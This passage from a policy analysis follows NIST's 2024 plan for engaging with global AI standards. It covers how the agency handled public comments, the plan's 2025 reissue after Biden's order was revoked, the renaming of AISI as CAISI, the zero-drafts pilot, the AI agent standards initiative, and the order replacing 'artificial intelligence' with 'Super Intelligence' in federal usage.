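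NIST kept the basic model of voluntary, privately led standards and its preference for international standards over national ones. It had made little progress on open-source software. In 2019 it recommended open-source projects as another way to develop standards, and in 2024 it wrote that the relationship between open-source software and standards needed more work.

### What commenters asked for and what they got

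NIST published the draft on 29 April 2024, and the Federal Register (2024) notice set a comment deadline of 2 June. That gave the public almost five weeks, twice as long as in 2019. NIST received 57 comments, and its public list names at least 36 of the commenters, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Lockheed Martin, the RAND Corporation, and the attorney general of Tennessee with 13 other states. ANSI had used *Mitigate AI Risks and Support Innovation* (2024) to invite contributions to its coordinated response.

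Business groups mostly wanted NIST to protect the existing system of voluntary standards and industry leadership. Business Roundtable, which represents more than 200 chief executives, supported this approach, as did BSA and TechNet (2024), an association of technology executives. NIST kept it in the July text, though it would probably have done so anyway, since federal policy already favoured private leadership.

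Business Roundtable had less success with its more specific requests. It wanted stricter standards for the uses of AI with the highest risk and impact. NIST recommended risk-based management and flexibility for different settings, but did not say that standards should become stricter as risk rises. The group also wanted NIST to stress the advantages of the American model over other governments' "top-down" systems. It said NIST's draft had described such systems as slow and as used by both friends and adversaries. In July NIST still described top-down systems, but no longer in terms of friends and adversaries, and it described standards development in general as slow. It recommended using existing procedures to shorten the process, which answers the group's concern about speed.

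BSA's requests about particular topics are easier to trace. BSA wanted NIST to keep supply chain transparency, meaning information about the software, data and models that go into an AI system, and NIST kept it in the top tier. BSA also asked NIST to remove "upstream reporting", in which the companies and people using a system tell its developer about problems they find. The draft had listed this as a separate second-tier topic. In July, NIST moved it under transparency instead of removing it, and said it needed further research before standardisation.

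Credo AI, a company that sells tools for AI governance, made a longer list of requests. Gamboa (2024), in *Credo AI's Comments on NIST’s Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*, set them out:

- *Standard ways to share model and data cards*, which are short documents describing a model or dataset. NIST named both among the methods that researchers had studied well enough to lay the groundwork for standards.
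- *Definitions of "algorithmic discrimination", "risk assessment" and "AI impact assessment".* NIST included none of these in its examples of terms that needed work, though it said the examples were not complete.
- *A standard for auditing how organisations manage AI risk.* NIST did not add a separate topic. It left conformity assessment in the second tier and noted that work on assessing compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 had already begun.
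- *Mutual recognition agreements*, to make it easier to comply with rules in several countries. NIST did not recommend them.
- *Voluntary, anonymous reporting on who adopts standards.* NIST partly agreed. It suggested that adopters help track use and share their experience, but did not propose an anonymous system.

The last request addresses a serious gap in the evidence on whether standards work. NIST itself called for more research on the question and observed that existing studies mostly look at individual examples. One NIST study had estimated that the agency's encryption standard produced $250 billion in economic benefits over 20 years, but a comparable estimate for AI standards would require knowing who uses them.

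SIIA also wanted grants to help small and medium-sized American companies attend international standards meetings, and accepted that Congress might have to provide the money. NIST recommended handbooks, training and workshops, some in partnership with the Small Business Administration, but no grants for these companies. It did suggest using foreign assistance funds to support participants from partner countries.

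TechNet worried that social considerations would distract from consistent and unbiased methods of evaluation. It accepted that individual countries might consider their own cultural risks, but wanted international agreements to be based on science. NIST kept social considerations and human rights in the final plan. Both positions have some merit, because a committee can measure a system's error rate without agreeing on human rights, but it has to decide which errors matter and which groups to test. TechNet also asked for a private-sector role when governments discuss standards among themselves, and NIST included one in its actions for the State Department and the International Trade Administration. In a public statement, TechNet warned of "hostile nations" trying to set AI standards, but NIST did not use such language in the July text.

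The Consumer Technology Association, an industry group that writes its own standards, also commented. In July, NIST listed four of those standards as horizontal AI standards. Two privacy groups on NIST's list of commenters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the World Privacy Forum, do work closer to consumers' interests. None of the 36 named commenters is mainly a human rights organisation, although NIST gave attention to human rights. NIST widened the draft's topic of security to "security and privacy", which suited the privacy groups' concerns, though others may have asked for the change too.

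The list also included Control AI, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, and Conjecture, an AI safety company. In the July text, NIST removed the draft's separate topic on safety and did not treat the most capable models as a subject of their own.

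## What happened to the 2024 plan after January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the Commerce Department's duty to report on the plan's priority actions. The report was due two days later.

The report does not appear on NIST's web pages about the plan or about NIST's presidential mandates. On its page for the July 2024 edition, NIST still promises an "implementation plan" describing what agencies would do over the following 180 days, but doesn't link to one. In the plan, NIST had promised a report on actions already under way. These may have been two documents or two descriptions of the same one. The Department may also have delivered something privately before Biden left office. Without a published copy, outsiders can't tell which actions agencies had begun in the plan's first six months.

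### What the revocation removed

Agencies could no longer cite the President's policy as a reason to follow the plan, and nobody had to account for progress on it. The plan remained available. It had never been binding, so a new president had little in it to cancel.

NIST also kept its duties under the 2020 act on AI and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. In the 2022 act, Congress directed NIST to support technical standards and guidelines that promote "safe and trustworthy AI systems", according to NIST's summary. NIST could therefore lawfully continue nearly all its own work under the plan.

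On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). He ordered an action plan within 180 days and a review of anything done under Biden's order that might conflict with the new policy. The 2024 plan fell within its scope. But NIST points out that the White House fact sheet issued with the order also cited a NIST plan for strengthening engagement in AI standards. This was presumably the 2019 plan. The new administration objected to Biden's mandate but did not oppose federal work on AI standards as such.

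### The 2025 edition

NIST reissued the plan on 29 April 2025 with what it called "minor editorial updates". For the new abstract, NIST adapted a paragraph from the front of the July 2024 text, much of it word for word. A comparison of the two versions shows some of what it edited:

- *Executive Order 14110.* NIST removed the statement that it had developed the plan under section 11(b). It also stopped linking its December 2023 request for information to the order.
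- *AISI.* NIST no longer mentioned its discussion of the draft with the AI Safety Institute's consortium.
- *USAID.* NIST still named the agency as a contributor.
- *Human rights.* The paragraph did not cover the subject in either version, so it gives no clue to what happened to the separate box on human rights in the July text. There, NIST had pointed readers to a guide to applying the AI RMF alongside human rights law, which the State Department wrote with help from NIST and USAID.

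The visible edits concern the plan's history more than its advice, which is consistent with NIST's description of them. NIST also kept the ranking of topics, and its March 2026 slides show the same three tiers. Around mid-2026, a senior NIST official still listed the 2024 plan among the agency's standards projects (Schlenoff, 2026, *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*).

The 2025 edition no longer lists Elham Tabassi, the only person who was an author of both the 2019 and 2024 plans, though it still lists the other three authors. NIST gave no reason for the change.

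### New leadership, new aims

In February 2025, before the reissue, Axios (2025) reported on planned staff cuts at NIST and the safety institute. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that losing so many technical employees would undermine American leadership in AI. Fortune (2025) contrasted the planned cuts with new Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's earlier remark to senators that NIST had "some of the greatest scientists in the world". In March, a group of organisations wrote to Lutnick in NIST's defence. Their letter, i2Coalition's *Advancing American AI Leadership* (2025), stressed that NIST's AI work had begun in Trump's first term.

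In June 2025, Lutnick turned AISI into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, he argued that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said CAISI would help American firms innovate while keeping their systems secure. The new centre looks for vulnerabilities in American and foreign systems and serves as the industry's main contact in government. It later agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). AISI had also planned to start with national security risks, so its practical work changed less than the new name suggests. Despite the word "Standards" in CAISI's name, another part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, coordinates the government's involvement in AI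 standards.

The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, contains more than 90 policy actions. NIST leads 31 of them and supports 15, according to its slides. The plan's main provision on standards is for the State and Commerce departments to "vigorously advocate" in international bodies for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". In 2024, NIST had suggested that the same departments take on the milder task of agreeing on shared principles for AI standards with allies.

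One practical argument for the tougher aim is that American companies acting separately may struggle against delegations funded by other governments. NIST's slides encourage people to form coalitions against "ill-founded work". But national members vote on SC 42's drafts, so American experts need other countries' support. In 2024, NIST wrote that people around the world would adopt standards more widely if they saw them as neutral between nations. Foreign delegates may find it harder to see them that way when NIST officials talk, as Schlenoff did, of positioning the United States "to dominate in the AI technical standards arena".

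Mathias Risse, writing for Harvard Kennedy School, criticised the administration's AI policy more broadly for leaving no place for human rights. A critic in Tech Policy Press argued that CAISI "does not seem interested in collaboration, but in capture", though the critic thought AISI had also served American dominance.

### Which government actions continued

The table covers 11 of the plan's 21 government actions, with a judgement of how each stood in late 2026. "No public trace" means NIST gave no example in its 2026 presentations on standards, so agencies may have acted without publicity.

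| Action recommended in 2024 | Suggested leads | Evidence by late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put resources and experts into priority standards projects | NIST, Homeland Security, FDA | NIST contributes to more than a dozen SC 42 projects | Continued at NIST |
| Consult companies and civil society | NIST | Comments and listening sessions on zero drafts | Continued |
| Share priorities between agencies | NIST, Homeland Security | Coordination working group still in place | Continued |
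| Direct research toward priority topics | NSF, NIST and four others | NIST still studies testing, but has added AI agents | Changed |
| Encourage recipients of federal research money to take part | NSF, NIST | No example | No public trace |
| Translate key documents | NIST, State | No example | No public trace |
| Agree shared principles with allies | State, Commerce | New aim of countering "authoritarian influence" | Changed |
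| Include standards in bilateral talks and AISI's partnerships | State, NSF, International Trade Administration | CAISI has replaced AISI | Changed |
| Use foreign assistance to support participants from partner countries | State, USAID and two others | USAID closed | Lost a lead agency |
| Engage countries at different stages of development | State, International Trade Administration, USAID | USAID closed | Lost a lead agency |
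| Expand coordination through standards attachés and exchanges | State, Commerce, USAID | USAID closed | Lost a lead agency |

USAID stopped running foreign assistance on 1 July 2025, when the State Department took over its remaining programmes. NIST had suggested the State Department as a lead for all three of USAID's actions, so the department could still carry them out, but it would have to do so without USAID's staff and contacts in developing countries. The absence of those countries from standards work had been a major concern in 2024.

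The evidence is strongest for NIST's own work in SC 42. In March 2026 NIST listed specific projects, which it had not done in its 2022 report to Congress, and they came from all three tiers. They include an amendment adding generative AI terms to the vocabulary standard (top tier), conformity assessment schemes (second tier) and a framework for teams of people and machines (third tier). NIST also contributes to a series on AI testing with two parts on red-teaming, a practice it had said in 2024 might need more study before standardisation. SC 42 evidently took up some topics while NIST still ranked them lower. Not all of this activity can be attributed to the plan, because NIST already worked with SC 42 and did not say when it had joined each project.

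### Zero drafts

The zero drafts project is the most plausible effect of the 2024 plan. In the plan, NIST recommended taking shared ideas into standards bodies faster and involving a wider range of people, and the project tries to do both. Jesse Dunietz, who is the plan's first-named author and leads NIST's AI standards and guidelines group, presented the project at ANSI's 2026 summit in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*. But NIST says the idea responds to repeated requests, so it might have tried something similar without the plan.

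NIST announced the pilot in March 2025. The process works like this:

1. *Choose a topic.* NIST offered four and asked which to prioritise. It chose documentation of AI datasets and models, and testing (TEVV).
2. *Publish an outline.* NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* came out in July 2025. An outline on documentation followed in September, in NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025).
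3. *Write a full draft.* NIST published one on documentation on 30 July 2026, by Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*.
4. *Revise it.* NIST took comments on that draft until 16 September and said the next version might be the final one.
5. *Submit it to a standards body.* The body can then decide whether to start a project, and its members can change the text.

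At the end of July 2026, the documentation draft was at the fourth step and the TEVV draft was still an outline. Schlenoff's slides describe both as published zero drafts, probably because he counted the outline as one. NIST published its first full draft almost 17 months after announcing the pilot. A well-prepared proposal could save time in committee, so the process may not be slow overall, but no zero draft has yet tested this.

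The documentation draft contains templates for describing datasets and models consistently. It offers a starting point for organisations that lack the resources to design their own, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026). If both developers used the templates, a buyer comparing two models could look for the same information about each.

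The TEVV draft will be more general. NIST wants a framework to help organisations define requirements and plan tests, without concentrating on particular methods. This matches its 2024 view that broad testing principles were readier for standards than many individual tests. The US Chamber of Commerce praised the process as science-based and inclusive in its comments on the outline (Richards, 2025, *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*).

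However, NIST was still building the research base for testing. When it gave the topic a top-tier rating in 2024, it cited its own report, AI 200-2, as one of the foundations, but listed it as "to be published". NIST released a first draft two years later, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The draft sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design their own evaluations.

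### Synthetic content and the renamed consortium

NIST left two topics out of the pilot, both from the plan's top tier: concepts and terminology, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content. NIST says it relied on public input to choose topics and tried to avoid overlap with existing standards projects, and that it may return to both topics if it extends the pilot. Overlap is a reasonable explanation for leaving out terminology, since SC 42 was already amending its vocabulary standard. It seems a weaker explanation for leaving out synthetic content. Others were already working on metadata standards, but the proposed draft could also have covered ways of measuring how well watermarks and other techniques work.

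Politics may have influenced NIST's priorities too. In March 2025, the month it launched the pilot, NIST sent members of the AISI consortium a new research agreement. In it, NIST told participating scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update. These instructions show that the administration was changing the terms on which outside researchers worked with NIST, but they do not explain why NIST chose zero drafts.

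In May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited new members. FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* noted that the change continued the administration's move away from "safety". NIST said the group would keep some of its earlier work and expand into innovation and adoption. Craig Burkhardt, NIST's deputy director, defended the wider scope as a way to draw on more organisations' skills in measuring AI.

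ExecutiveGov lists six task groups. Two support work on the zero drafts' subjects, TEVV and documentation. The other four work on tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, gaps in evaluation science, chemical and biological security, and the weaknesses of generative AI, including bias. The generative AI group works with the intelligence community's research agency, partly to make language models more useful for intelligence analysis. None of the six is devoted to content provenance.

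NIST is still studying the subject. In a pilot for its generative AI programme, it found that AI-written summaries increasingly resembled human writing, but that detection models could still tell them apart reasonably well. Schlenoff listed further tests of synthetic speech and of watermarks in AI-generated images among its upcoming work. These tests could supply the evidence of effectiveness that NIST asked for in 2024, although it is not drafting a standard on the topic.

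### AI agents bring protocols back

In February 2026, NIST began the AI Agent Standards Initiative, on a subject with no place of its own in the 2024 ranking. An AI agent plans and carries out a task in several steps without waiting for instructions at each one. CAISI, the Information Technology Laboratory and other agencies share the work, which Schlenoff divides into three parts:

- *Industry standards.* NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and writes voluntary guidelines, while seeking a leading role on agents in international standards bodies.
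- *Community protocols.* It works with developers to remove barriers between different agent protocols and invests in open-source projects.
- *Research.* It studies how agents can prove their identity and how to test their security.

In February, NIST published a concept paper on problems that arise when AI agents deal with each other. For example, when a company's purchasing agent contacts a supplier's sales agent, the supplier needs to know whom the purchasing agent represents and how much it may spend, and the two systems need a common way to exchange this information. NIST received more than 600 emails in response to the paper. Respondents wanted it to build on existing protocols instead of starting again. According to Schlenoff, no consensus standards for agents existed yet.

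The initiative partly reverses NIST's 2024 decision to drop networking from its priorities, because agents that deal with other organisations' systems need common protocols. Developers are writing some of these protocols outside formal standards bodies, which makes the 2024 plan's unanswered question about open-source software more urgent.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. It defines the new term using the existing legal definition of AI, so both terms cover the same systems. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that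 Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

NIST's *ICSP Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence (SI) Standards (CWGSIS) Charter*, updated on 18 November, gives the coordination working group a new title. The group's members still coordinate agencies' positions on draft standards and must meet at least three times a year. The charter lapses three years after approval unless the parent committee renews it, and the committee can dissolve the group at any time.

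Trump defended "Super Intelligence" as a more accurate term, and Guy Zidkia, a technology executive who spoke to Giella, thought it reflected where AI was heading. But Zidkia also said that superintelligence usually means intelligence that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. Most systems covered by SC 42's standards do not fit that description. If American officials used the federal term in committee comments, experts from other countries could easily misunderstand which systems they meant.

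Federal usage remained mixed in December. The Energy Department, for example, announced awards for "Super Intelligence" research, but half of the 12 listed science projects still had "AI" in their names. Representative Ted Lieu of California said Congress would not adopt the new term for AI in general. The laws that give NIST its standards duties still use the term "artificial intelligence", and Trump's order cannot change them.
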